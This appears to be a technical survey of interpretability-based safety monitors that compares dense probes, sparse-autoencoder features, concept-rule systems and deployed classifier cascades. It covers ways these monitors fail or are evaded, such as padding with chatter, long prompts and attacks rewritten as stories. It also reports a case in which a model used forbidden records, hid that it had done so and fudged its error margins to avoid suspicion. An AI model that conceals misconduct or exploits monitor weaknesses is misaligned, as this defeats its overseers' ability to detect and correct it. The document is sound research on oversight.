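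The text classifier, which weights words and word pairs in the material the agent has read, did as well as the probe or better. For user tasks absent from the training data, the two were about equal on Qwen and OLMo, and the probe led by 0.05 on Mistral. An auditor can read word weights directly, so using an opaque dense probe for this purpose would be justified only if it worked where the text is missing or unreliable. Neither was precise enough to use alone. When set to catch 90% of the unsafe Qwen cases, the probe also flagged 34% of the attacked cases that were safe, and the text classifier flagged 39%.

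A classifier trained on the written descriptions predicted obedience with an AUROC of only 0.570, compared with 0.853 for the activations they described. With three descriptions of each activation instead of one, the AUROC rose to 0.704. In one task, the user asked for the date of a yoga class, and a hidden instruction got Qwen to send an email. Some descriptions of this case mentioned trades and harvesting errors, which appear in neither the task nor the attack. A keyword system that sorts the descriptions by type of risk classified the case as harmless.

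When the descriptions did help a classifier, as in detecting an attack, Sinha attributes the improvement to shallow differences in vocabulary, such as more mentions of actions than of queries. A monitor built on readable text thus learned the same kind of shortcut as a dense probe. The test used short descriptions from a single public verbalizer for a small model, so a stronger verbalizer might preserve more of what the activations contain.

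## Can a monitor be built from concepts named in advance?

In the monitors described so far, training found directions in the activations, and a language model then guessed what they stood for. Another approach is to name the concepts first. People list the concepts on which an alarm is allowed to depend, train a detector for each, and combine the detectors in a rule that anyone can read. This avoids the risk that a dictionary lacks a needed concept, but people have to think of the right concepts and collect examples of them.

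### A rule with named parts

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from computer security, where defenders have long shared detection rules for tools such as Snort and YARA. Its basic units are 23 "cognitive elements", small things that a model may be doing or discussing at a given token. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money, and seven are topics, such as taxes or payment tools. The rest are tasks and behaviors, including building trust, making threats and posing as a human.

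GPT-4.1 writes 300 short training texts for each element. One text for threats reads "You will regret this unless you pay me." The builder then prompts the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the named element, and records the model's activations as it writes. Detectors trained on these activations were more accurate than those trained on activations from the unrevised texts.

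The activations are attention outputs from about 14 middle and late layers, not the residual stream. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. A small neural network processes the activations in segments of five tokens and gives each of the 23 elements a score between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a yes or no. The monitor keeps a record of every element that has appeared, and in these experiments the record usually goes back to the start of the conversation.

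A rule is a logical formula over these yes-or-no values. Two examples are

phishing: create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

tax scam: threaten AND taxation

When a formula becomes true, the monitor can stop the model or replace its answer, and a reviewer can see which elements and tokens caused the alarm. The training texts and rules are plain text, so organizations that use different models can share them and train detectors on their own models. Rozenfeld and colleagues applied one set of texts and rules to four open models. They also published a tool that uses language models to draft the elements, texts and rules from a description of what the monitor should catch.

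People can read such rules and quickly spot problems before anyone runs them. The rule against election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which, read literally, also covers a neutral article about how primaries work. One condition in the readable version of the phishing rule is that the model tells the user to grant something, but the formula printed next to it uses the element for providing something.

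### False alarms on related and on ordinary conversations

The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, with Mistral 7B as the monitored model. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse dialogues and 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects. Fifty of the misuse dialogues were used only to set thresholds. The table compares GAVEL with a dense classifier that uses the same kind of activations and with two commercial guards that read only the text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse dialogues flagged and the share of harmless dialogues not flagged.

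| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positives, related dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.4% |
| Dense classifier | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |

Two categories account for most of the dense classifier's false positives. It flagged 35% of the harmless dialogues related to phishing and 12% of those related to elections. In the other seven categories its AUROC was at least 0.98.

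The dense classifier was also handicapped by its training data, which contained 9,000 misuse dialogues and no harmless ones, so it had no examples of how ordinary advice about email differs from phishing. GAVEL's detectors were not trained on harmless dialogues either, but anyone building a dense probe for real use would include some. Legilimens, another dense monitor in the comparison, was trained on 9,000 harmless dialogues and still flagged 70% of the related harmless ones. However, it ran on a different model, and its harmless examples may not have resembled the misuse. DeepMind's dense probe for harmful intent did very well after its builders added harmless tasks that contained harmful text. The results therefore favor named parts over a dense classifier with poor training data, but they don't show how named parts compare with a dense probe trained on harmless examples that closely resemble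 misuse.

On ordinary conversations, though, GAVEL raised more false alarms than the dense classifier. It flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of exchanges with an assistant, and 0.8% of everyday dialogues from a second collection, while the dense classifier flagged 3% and 0%. A service with a million conversations like those in UltraChat would get 88,000 false alarms from GAVEL. GAVEL's false positive rate also varies between tests in the same paper. For shopping scams it is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in another and 14% in a third, so an operator would have to measure it again on the service's own traffic.

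GPT-4.1 wrote both the detectors' training texts and the test dialogues, which may have made the test easier. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested GAVEL on samples from three public datasets, using elements and rules their tool had drafted. GAVEL caught 76% to 98% of the harmful texts, but the researchers report no false positive rates for these samples. The tests in other languages are more convincing. With detectors trained only on English texts, GAVEL caught 86% to 98% of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin and flagged at most 2% of the related harmless dialogues.

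They also compared GAVEL with GPT-4, which read the dialogues with the same definitions in its prompt. Each caught about 94% of ordinary misuse. When an attacker padded the dialogues with harmless chatter, GPT-4's average fell to 23% while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. Rozenfeld and colleagues credit this to reading activations, but GAVEL's memory must also help, because chatter can't remove an element once it has appeared. A monitor that reads text could have the same protection if it judged a conversation in pieces and kept the results.

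### How errors combine

A rule's error rates depend on those of its detectors and on whether the detectors make their mistakes together. Suppose that a monitor for tax scams flags a conversation if A or (B and C), where the detectors have these invented rates:

| Detector | Scams on which it goes off | Harmless conversations on which it goes off |
|---|---|---|
| A: poses as a tax official | 60% | 1% |
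| B: threatens | 90% | 5% |
| C: asks for payment | 90% | 10% |

If the errors are independent, B and C both go off on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scams and on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of harmless conversations. The rule misses a scam only if A misses it and at least one of B and C does too. This happens for 0.40 × 0.19 = 7.6% of scams, so the rule catches 92.4%. Its false positive rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.995, or 1.5%. The rule catches more scams than any one of its detectors and raises far fewer false alarms than B or C.

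Correlated errors remove much of this benefit. If B and C go off with probabilities b and c, and the correlation between them is ρ, then

P(B and C) = bc + ρ √(b(1 − b) c(1 − c))

In the next table, A stays independent and only the overlap between B and C changes. In the last row, C flags every harmless conversation that B flags, and the two miss exactly the same scams.

| B and C | Scams caught | False positives |
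|---|---|---|
| Independent | 92.4% | 1.5% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 96.0% | 6.0% |

The rule catches slightly more scams as the overlap grows, but its false positives quadruple, because requiring both B and C protects against false alarms only if a harmless text that triggers one seldom triggers the other. Overlap between detectors joined by OR instead lowers both false positives and the number of scams caught, since the second detector flags few texts that the first doesn't flag.

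The detectors are unlikely to be independent in practice. A real letter from a debt collector threatens the reader and asks for payment, so B and C would both correctly go off. In GAVEL, one network computes all 23 scores from the same activations, so an unusual text could distort several scores at once. An auditor can measure the overlap by running the detectors on harmless conversations and comparing the rate at which two go off together to the product of their separate rates.

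Memory has a similar drawback. If a detector wrongly fires on 0.1% of five-token segments, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-segment conversation is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. Real errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the figure. But a threshold that works on short conversations may still be too low for long ones.

### When training fits the rule

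A builder can also let training decide how to combine the concepts. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, trace this design, the concept bottleneck model, to work by Koh and colleagues from 2020. It has two steps:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The function g turns an input x into scores for a list of concepts, and f computes the verdict from those scores alone. An auditor can therefore change a concept's score and see how the verdict changes. GAVEL has the same structure, except that a person writes f as a logical formula.

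The original design needs a fixed list of concepts and training examples labeled for each concept, which are hard to get for open-ended text. Ranjbar and colleagues use neither. They attach a small module at several layers of a text classifier. The module turns each token's activations into a short list of concept values and multiplies each value by a gate between 0 and 1, so a concept can be on for one token and off for another. The classifier's final step uses only weighted averages of the gated values. Extra terms in the training loss penalize using many concepts or duplicate ones. Language models name the concepts after training, so the names are guesses, as they are for SAE features.

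Their results still show how much accuracy a bottleneck costs:

| Task | Measure | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | F1 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| News topics (4) | Accuracy | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| Emotions (28) | Macro F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 |

The loss is small on the first two tasks and larger on the emotions, especially the rare ones. It shrinks if the builder first trains an ordinary classifier, freezes it, and then fits only the bottleneck and the final step. That version scored 0.509 on the emotions. It is also the most like a monitor, because the underlying model doesn't change.

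On the news task, Ranjbar and colleagues also ran CB-LLM, an earlier system that gets its concepts from a language model before training. Its accuracy was 0.945, so naming the concepts in advance did not reduce accuracy there. Its concepts also matched individual news topics far better, with a purity of 0.82 compared with 0.51. But these results come from a single run on an easy task with four possible answers.

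A fitted f can make the names misleading, however, because a concept's score may carry information that its name does not convey. This is called leakage. Suppose a toxicity monitor has scores for "insult" and "anger", and mentioning a religion raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. Training could give "insult" a weight of +10 and "anger" a weight of −10, so that a mention of religion would add 2 to the total before the sigmoid. An auditor who reads the names would think the monitor only weighs insults against anger.

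Ranjbar and colleagues warn that mentions of identity can remain in the concepts their models learn. When they swapped the identity terms in comments, the toxicity score before the sigmoid changed by 0.45 on average. A verdict can therefore depend on identity terms even though it passes through a bottleneck. This doesn't prove leakage in the strict sense, in which a concept's score carries information beyond what its name covers, because these concepts had no names during training.

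GAVEL's thresholds make it less exposed to leakage. Scores of 0.8 and 0.9 both become a yes, which discards the small differences that a fitted f could exploit. A person writing a formula can't exploit those differences by accident either. But thresholds can't fix a detector that responds to the wrong thing. If the "threaten" detector also responds to stern legal language, that error affects every rule that uses it.

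### Is each named detector just another dense probe?

The most serious objection to this approach is that the concept detectors are still opaque. The formula "threaten AND taxation" is readable, but it relies on a detector for threats that is a learned function of the activations, which nobody can read. In GAVEL that function is a three-layer neural network, which takes in more than 50,000 numbers per token for Mistral 7B and is considerably harder to inspect than a linear probe.

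The same objection applies to an SAE trained to contain chosen concepts. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, reserve one feature for each of 26 labeled concepts, including toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal data. They add a second term to the reconstruction loss, which for one reserved feature f_i and its label y_i is

L_i = −[y_i log f_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − f_i)]

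A guided feature is close to being a dense probe inside a dictionary. Like a dense probe, it is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the activations and is trained with the usual probe loss, except that only a limited number of features may be active at once.

On Llama 3 8B, the best single feature for a concept had an average accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.70 in an ordinary SAE, which needed about 41 features to match that. For each of the 26 concepts, the best feature was the one reserved for it, so an auditor does not have to search for the right feature and can read one name instead of the dozens an ordinary dictionary might give. But the main comparison is with an SAE trained without labels. Guided features resemble dense probes, and comparing them with dense probes trained on the same labels would show whether guided features detect the concepts any better.

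Guidance also leaves traces of the concept elsewhere in the dictionary. In the scores Härle and colleagues report, removing the reserved toxicity feature lowers the best single-feature accuracy only from 0.78 to 0.71, which is still slightly better than the best feature of the ordinary SAE. This doesn't affect a monitor that reads only the reserved feature, but an auditor who deletes that feature from a larger classifier could be wrong to assume that the classifier can no longer use information about toxicity.

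The reply to the objection is that each detector can be tested alone, and a narrow concept is easier to test than a broad one. People may disagree about whether a long conversation is a scam, but they will mostly agree on whether a sentence contains a threat. They can also write good near misses, such as a news report about a threat or a threat in a novel. A test set for threats can then be reused for every rule that includes that element. The results of Härle and colleagues suggest that narrow concepts also make better detectors, since their guided features averaged 0.91 on the kinds of personal data and 0.78 on toxicity. The researchers propose splitting toxicity into parts such as hate speech and profanity.

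GAVEL's detectors need such tests because of how they are trained. When the builder records the model's activations for an element, the model's instructions name that element, and no such instruction is present in real use. A detector could therefore learn to recognize a model that has been told to think about threats, which may not be quite the same as a model that is making one. The training labels are also incomplete. Each text is labeled with only one element, so "You will regret this unless you pay me" counts as an example of a threat but not of telling the user to send something, though it does both. GAVEL still did well on the test dialogues, but those were whole conversations scored by whole rules, and a rule can give the right answer when one of its detectors is wrong.

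Good results for each detector don't guarantee a good rule either. In the invented example, separate tests of B and C would give the same rates whether or not the two make their mistakes together. An auditor has to test each detector to check whether its name is right, and then test the complete rule.

### What the list of names leaves out

A list of concepts covers only what people thought to include. A dense probe trained on examples of scams can detect a trick that nobody has named, whereas GAVEL can respond to a new trick only through its 23 elements. One remedy is to start from a large set of features that people have already examined and keep track of what the set fails to cover.

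Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one SAE jointly on four models, so that a single list of 65,536 features describes all of them. They label these features once. When a new model arrives, they keep the features fixed and fit only a new decoder D, which rebuilds the new model's activations h from the feature values z. Whatever the decoder can't rebuild is the residual:

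r = h − D z

A second, smaller SAE learns features from r alone. Its features have no vetted names, but the auditor knows they describe something the shared dictionary did not capture.

To test this, Wu and Che trained hidden habits into Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. They ranked the residual features by how much more active they were on texts that showed the habit than on control texts. A feature for the habit came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE trained on the altered model and 9th in a dictionary trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the top six residual directions while the model generated text reduced the share of answers showing the habit from 100% to zero.

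The ranking needs examples of the habit, so the auditor must already have noticed or suspected it. The planted habits were also unusual and absent from the four reference models. Wu and Che point out that a bad habit shared by all four would look normal. The shared features also left unexplained 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's, so the residual contains much ordinary material alongside anything suspicious.

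The shared features are also difficult to use in a monitor because their values z come from the four reference models, which have to read the text too. For a given text, the list of active features shows how those four models represent it, and the list is the same whichever new model the auditor is studying. Only the decoder differs. Wu and Che therefore count an active feature as evidence about the new model only with further support, such as a change in behavior when they alter the feature.

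The split could still help audit a dense probe. As with an ordinary SAE, the auditor can divide the probe's score into contributions from the features, which in this case have been vetted, and a remainder that the features don't explain. Wu and Che did not try this, but an alarm that came mostly from the remainder would be a good candidate for human review.

### Correcting a rule without retraining

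Named concepts have their clearest advantage over dense probes when an auditor finds a fault. If the election rule flags neutral articles, the builder can add a requirement, such as conspiratorial language, and use the new rule immediately, without collecting examples or retraining a detector. Anyone can see what changed by comparing the old and new formulas. A dense probe takes more work to repair, and the effects of the repair are harder to predict.

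The new rule still needs testing. It would miss propaganda that contains no conspiracy theories. GAVEL's formulas can also include NOT, which can remove false alarms, although none of the nine published rules uses it. A rule such as "threaten AND payment AND NOT legal notice" would not flag the debt collector, but a scammer could avoid the alarm by making the message look like a legal notice.

Corrections are this easy only if the necessary element already exists. Rozenfeld and colleagues built an additional rule to catch a model that slips advertising into medical advice, using the elements "build trust" and "healthcare". It caught 73% of cases, while GPT-4 caught 24%. Healthcare is not among the 23 elements, so the rule needed new training texts and a detector for it. Because one network computes every score, adding an element can change the other detectors, and the builder would have to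 test them again. Separate detectors would avoid this problem. The rule also includes no element for advertising, so an honest and reassuring answer to a medical question might satisfy it.

A concept bottleneck allows a different kind of correction. To make their toxicity classifier less sensitive to identity terms, Ranjbar and colleagues froze it and learned only a multiplier for each concept and a small shift in the final score. The average change in the score after swapping such terms fell from 0.45 to 0.24. The classifier also got better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones that mention an identity group, with AUROC rising from 0.905 to 0.934. But F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and the classifier became somewhat worse at recognizing toxic comments that mention a group. The experiment is good evidence that a bottleneck is a convenient place to make a correction. However, an optimizer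 chose the multipliers without using the concepts' names, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person who read the names would have known which concepts to turn down.

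## Which kind of monitor leads to better decisions in use, and at what cost?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both report using dense probes to screen requests to their commercial models. Rakuten's filter for personal data, which uses SAE features, is an exception. A monitor in daily use has to handle inputs of any length, keep false alarms very rare and add little computation per token, so a small lead on a benchmark is a poor guide to which kind to deploy.

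### Google DeepMind's probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such requests resemble the everyday questions of programmers and security staff, and an attacker can hide one in a huge block of code. The team used 3,175 training examples, none of them long, and tested the probes on inputs that included prompts of up to about a million tokens.

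Probes that average over tokens fail on such prompts. In an invented example, 100 tokens of an attack score +10 each and 899,900 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 for code alone. A design called MultiMax instead learns several directions v_i and takes the highest score along each:

score = Σ_i max_t (v_i · y_t)

Here y_t is the activation at token t after a small neural network has processed it. A long text can't dilute the attack, but it has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a stray high score. As a compromise, the team's preferred probe ("rolling attention" in the table) takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

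MultiMax applies max-pooling to learned directions instead of single coordinates of h, which gives dense probes the same kind of pooling that favored SAE probes in some earlier comparisons.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
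| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The last column combines error rates on nine test sets, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Training on long prompts worked well but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The rolling probe gets most of the benefit with far fewer resources.

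Kramár and colleagues say their preferred probe performs better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The table supports the cost claim, but it shows a lower error for Flash. Which monitor ranks higher depends on how heavily missed attacks are counted. When the team counted them a fifth as heavily, the probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%. That comparison somewhat favors the probe, because its builder can adjust its threshold to suit the new weights, while Flash only answered yes or no. The error bars are also wide. On attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%, so neither is safe against a determined attacker.

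The best results came from combining the probe with Flash. The probe's score determines the result when it is very high or very low, and Flash handles the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, and a version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash still did better than Flash.

The study didn't include an SAE probe, so it doesn't show that one would have failed. But the team knew such probes well, since Kramár and Nanda had worked on the Gemma Scope dictionaries and Engels had worked on the comparison of sparse and dense probes across 113 datasets.

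### Anthropic's probes on Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's monitor for jailbreaks used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The monitor scores an exchange while Claude is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway through.

This creates a difficulty in training, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe toward a score of 0.5 on the shared opening. The team instead minimizes

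L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, sigmoid(s_t)), where w_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u)

In this formula, s_t is the probe's output before the sigmoid, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, y is the label, and BCE is the usual loss for logistic regression. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty. This matches how the monitor works, since one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

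The probe is linear and reads every layer of the model at once. It missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe performed nearly as well as a separate classifier the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Anthropic therefore uses the probe to score every exchange and the Haiku classifier to read only those that score above a threshold. The final score is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This average is better than either score alone, partly because the two make fairly different mistakes. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of papers, calls this design strikingly similar to DeepMind's.

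The team tested four systems, listed here in the order they were developed. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Compute, first row = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
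| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in added compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports added compute of about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the original 2025 version. The final system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, with one in 198,000 attempts compared with two in 226,000 for another system, but these counts are too small to show a real difference. The final system's refusal rate is far below the original version's 0.38%, though slightly above those of the two systems before it.

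The refusal figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. At these rates, out of a million exchanges, the probe would pass on about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. Feature labels would add little at the first stage of such a system, because the second stage is a language model that reads the exchange itself. People would want reasons mainly for the refusals.

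### Sparse features in audits before release

Anthropic uses SAE features mostly to investigate models before release. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on such internal investigations. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic lists SAE features among its practical tools, along with methods that describe activations in words or trace how features influence one another.

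The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had told an early version of the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without saying it had seen it. It also widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

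No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which the investigators took as a sign of an accident. After the answer appeared, features for cheating became active, followed by features for avoiding suspicion. These later features support what the model's own reasoning already suggests. The conclusion that it was an accident is weaker, because the dictionary may have missed any bad intent.

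The investigators also suppressed and strengthened features to see how the model's behavior changed. In a task where the model was searching for login credentials, suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code made it return to ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening first increased misconduct. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this feature was active might therefore flag a model that was about to refuse.

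An investigator can tolerate such ambiguity. They start from a transcript that already looks suspicious and have time to read dozens of features and test the interesting ones. A false lead wastes some effort, and nobody has to set a threshold. A continuous monitor has to give a usable verdict on every exchange, most of them harmless, before anyone has looked at it. The cases in the Mythos card are good evidence that named features can help people understand an incident, but they don't measure how many incidents those features would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

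Even within the audit, Anthropic used other tools to estimate how often the model privately recognized a test. It used written descriptions of the model's activations and a dense probe. The descriptions suggested such recognition in only 7 of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so using a dense probe does not guarantee a good measurement either.

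### Choosing which programs to audit

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) compares monitors by the decisions they lead to. Its most relevant task uses solutions to programming problems, and half of the solutions contain a working backdoor. A monitor gives each solution a suspicion score, and a reviewer audits only those with the highest scores. Each unaudited backdoor counts as a violation.

Erramilli used 500 pairs of honest and backdoored programs for training, 200 for choosing settings and 744 for testing. To imitate real use, he drew 2,000 test populations in which only 1% of the programs had a backdoor and allowed the reviewer to audit 2%. A perfect monitor would miss nothing under this budget. These are the results for probes on layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B:

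| Input to the probe | Coefficients | AUROC | Average violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3,584 | 0.983 | 2.05 |
| Selected SAE features | 127 | 0.953 | 4.67 |
| The SAE's reconstruction of the activations | 3,584 | 0.954 | 4.79 |

The sparse probe misses more than twice as many backdoors as the dense probe, even though their AUROCs differ by only 0.03. This can happen because AUROC averages over all pairs of programs, while the reviewer sees only the 2% of programs ranked highest. Each population seems to contain 15 backdoors, since the worst monitors in the study miss almost 15 on average. If so, the reviewer sees about 86% of the backdoors with the dense probe and about 69% with the sparse probe.

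The probe on the reconstruction (last row) can use everything that the features preserve, yet it does no better than the 127 selected features. Selecting more features would probably not have helped, at least with a linear probe. The useful signal seems to lie in what this dictionary fails to reconstruct, which helps explain the gap. The same was true of DeepMind's probes on new jailbreaks. The sparse probe is also not easy to read, since it uses 127 features.

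The dictionary may not have been representative of SAE dictionaries. It had about 115 features active per token on these programs, compared with a reported 240, which suggests that the programs differ from its training text. Some programs were also longer than the 1,024 tokens used in training, but length explains little, because the AUROCs on shorter inputs were 0.956 and 0.983. Erramilli ran the comparison after the main results were known. He limits his claim to this dictionary, layer, task and feature-selection method, and says the result does not show that SAE features are unfit for safety monitoring.

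He found gaps in the same direction on two other models, using official dictionaries. The SAE probe missed 9.07 violations on Gemma 2 9B and 12.73 on Qwen3.5-9B, while a dense probe missed 4.95 and 6.60. A simple classifier that used only words and characters missed 9.05, so the SAE probes on these models were no better than a method that ignores activations. These dense probes read a program with no request for a verdict. Probes that read activations next to such a request missed only about 2 on both models, although this placement was the worse of the two on Qwen2.5.

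Another task shows that even a perfect classifier can lead to bad decisions. An assistant receives requests to read or delete files, some of them outside the user's permission, and the system can block only 10% of requests and send another 10% for review. A dense probe separated permitted from forbidden requests with an AUROC of 1.000, but it did not rank forbidden deletions above forbidden reads, which do less harm. Multiplying its score by the severity of the request lowered the AUROC to 0.954 but cut the average loss from 3.33 to 2.16. Replacing the probe with the model's own preference for "block" over "allow" reduced the loss to 1.74, the same as with perfect information.

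None of these tests involved attackers who knew about the monitor and adapted to it.

### What a false alarm costs the reviewers

ObserverBench gives every monitor the same number of audits. But a readable alarm might take less time to check, which could make up for some extra false alarms. The amount of time it must save depends on how rare violations are.

Let N be the number of requests, π the share that are violations, r the recall and f the false positive rate. The number of alarms is

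A = N [π r + (1 − π) f]

Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are violations. Suppose also that a dense and a sparse monitor each catch 90 of the violations, and that the dense one flags 0.5% of harmless requests. The table shows how much less time reviewers must spend on each alarm from the sparse monitor for the total review time to be the same as with the dense one.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | All alarms per day | Time each sparse alarm must save |
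|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (dense monitor) | 500 | 590 | |
| 0.6% | 599 | 689 | 14% |
| 0.75% | 749 | 839 | 30% |
| 1.0% | 999 | 1,089 | 46% |

If each of the dense monitor's opaque alarms takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them takes about 98 hours a day. The sparse monitor, with a false positive rate of 1%, would require the same time if each of its alarms took 5.4 minutes. Its false positive rate is only half a percentage point higher, but that nearly doubles the number of alarms because almost all of them come from the 99,900 harmless requests.

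A saving of 14% seems plausible. A saving of 46% would probably require labels that let reviewers dismiss many false alarms almost immediately. That is possible when an alarm rests on an obviously irrelevant feature, but the reviewer usually has to read the request anyway. A reviewer who trusts a wrong label may also dismiss a real violation. Neither Erramilli nor the two companies measured review time with and without feature labels, so there is no real data yet for the last column.

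The example also assumes equal recall. If the sparse monitor misses more violations at the same threshold, faster reviews help only if the team uses the saved time to lower the threshold and check more requests. In ObserverBench, a team whose reviews took half as long could audit 4% of programs instead of 2%, so it would be fairer to compare the two monitors at equal review hours than at equal numbers of audits. Using a dense probe to raise alarms and an SAE to explain them avoids the extra false alarms, but it saves reviewers time only if the explanations identify what actually triggered the probe.

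### Compute for each token

A dense linear probe on an activation with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 multiplications per token. The encoder of an SAE with 32,768 features needs

4,096 × 32,768 = 134,217,728

or about 134 million, which is 32,768 times as many. That ratio sounds decisive, but a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications to process a token. The encoder adds about 1.7% to this, and the dense probe adds practically nothing.

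A sparse probe that uses few features can take much less computation than the full encoder. In a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, each feature's activation depends only on its own encoder weights and threshold, so a monitor with k = 20 can compute just those 20 features. This takes 81,920 multiplications, as many as 20 dense probes. A TopK dictionary doesn't allow this shortcut, because the encoder must compare all the features to find the K largest. A reviewer who wants to see every active feature also needs the full encoder, but only for the texts that raise an alarm.

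A sparse monitor needs a lot of computation if it has to read every layer, as Anthropic's dense probe does. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on 46 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, which needs about 188,000 multiplications per token. Running a full encoder of the size given above at every layer would take about 6.2 billion, more than the roughly 4 billion needed by a separate 4-billion-parameter language model, which could read the text directly.

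Training a dictionary also takes compute. The encoder and decoder together have about 268 million weights, and a training step takes roughly three multiplications per weight for each token, or 0.8 billion. Producing the activations takes up to another 8 billion per token if the model has 8 billion parameters. Ghosh and colleagues used 500 million tokens for their reference dictionary. At that size, training takes about as much compute as the model would need to read 550 million tokens. A service with a million requests a day, at an assumed 500 tokens each, processes nearly that many tokens every day. A large company could therefore afford to train one dictionary, but training dictionaries for 46 layers, each several times to check that the features are stable, would take far more compute.

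### After the model changes

Developers often update their models, and any change to the weights can change what an activation means. Both kinds of monitor then need checking, but the sparse monitor has more parts that may stop working.

| Step after an update | Dense probe | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|
| Run the new model on the labeled texts | Yes | Yes |
| Train a new dictionary | No | Yes, unless the old one still works |
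| Label features and check the labels | No | Yes, for the features in use |
| Fit the weights and set the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Test on changed inputs and new attacks | Yes | Yes |

Keeping the old dictionary saves work but is risky. It may have contributed to the poor result on Qwen3.5-9B, where Erramilli used a dictionary from the base model to monitor a version that had been trained further. No matching dictionary was publicly available. The test can't show how much of the gap comes from this mismatch, because the sparse probes also did worse on the other two models.

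Developers face the same problem while a model is still in training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the Mythos card, Anthropic trained its dictionary on a snapshot from partway through the later stages of training and found that the effects of individual features on behavior often changed during those stages. A label that still fits the texts that activate a feature may therefore no longer describe how the feature affects behavior.

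A new dictionary avoids the mismatch but may contain largely different features, so an auditor may not be able to tell whether this month's alarms have the same causes as last month's. The shared dictionary that Wu and Che propose would keep the labels fixed but would require running its reference models on every text.

The labeled texts are the easiest part of a monitor to carry over to a new model. A company that stores its training examples, near misses and past false alarms as text can run them through each new model to rebuild either kind of monitor. It can also use them to check whether the new monitor repeats a fault that an auditor found in the old one.
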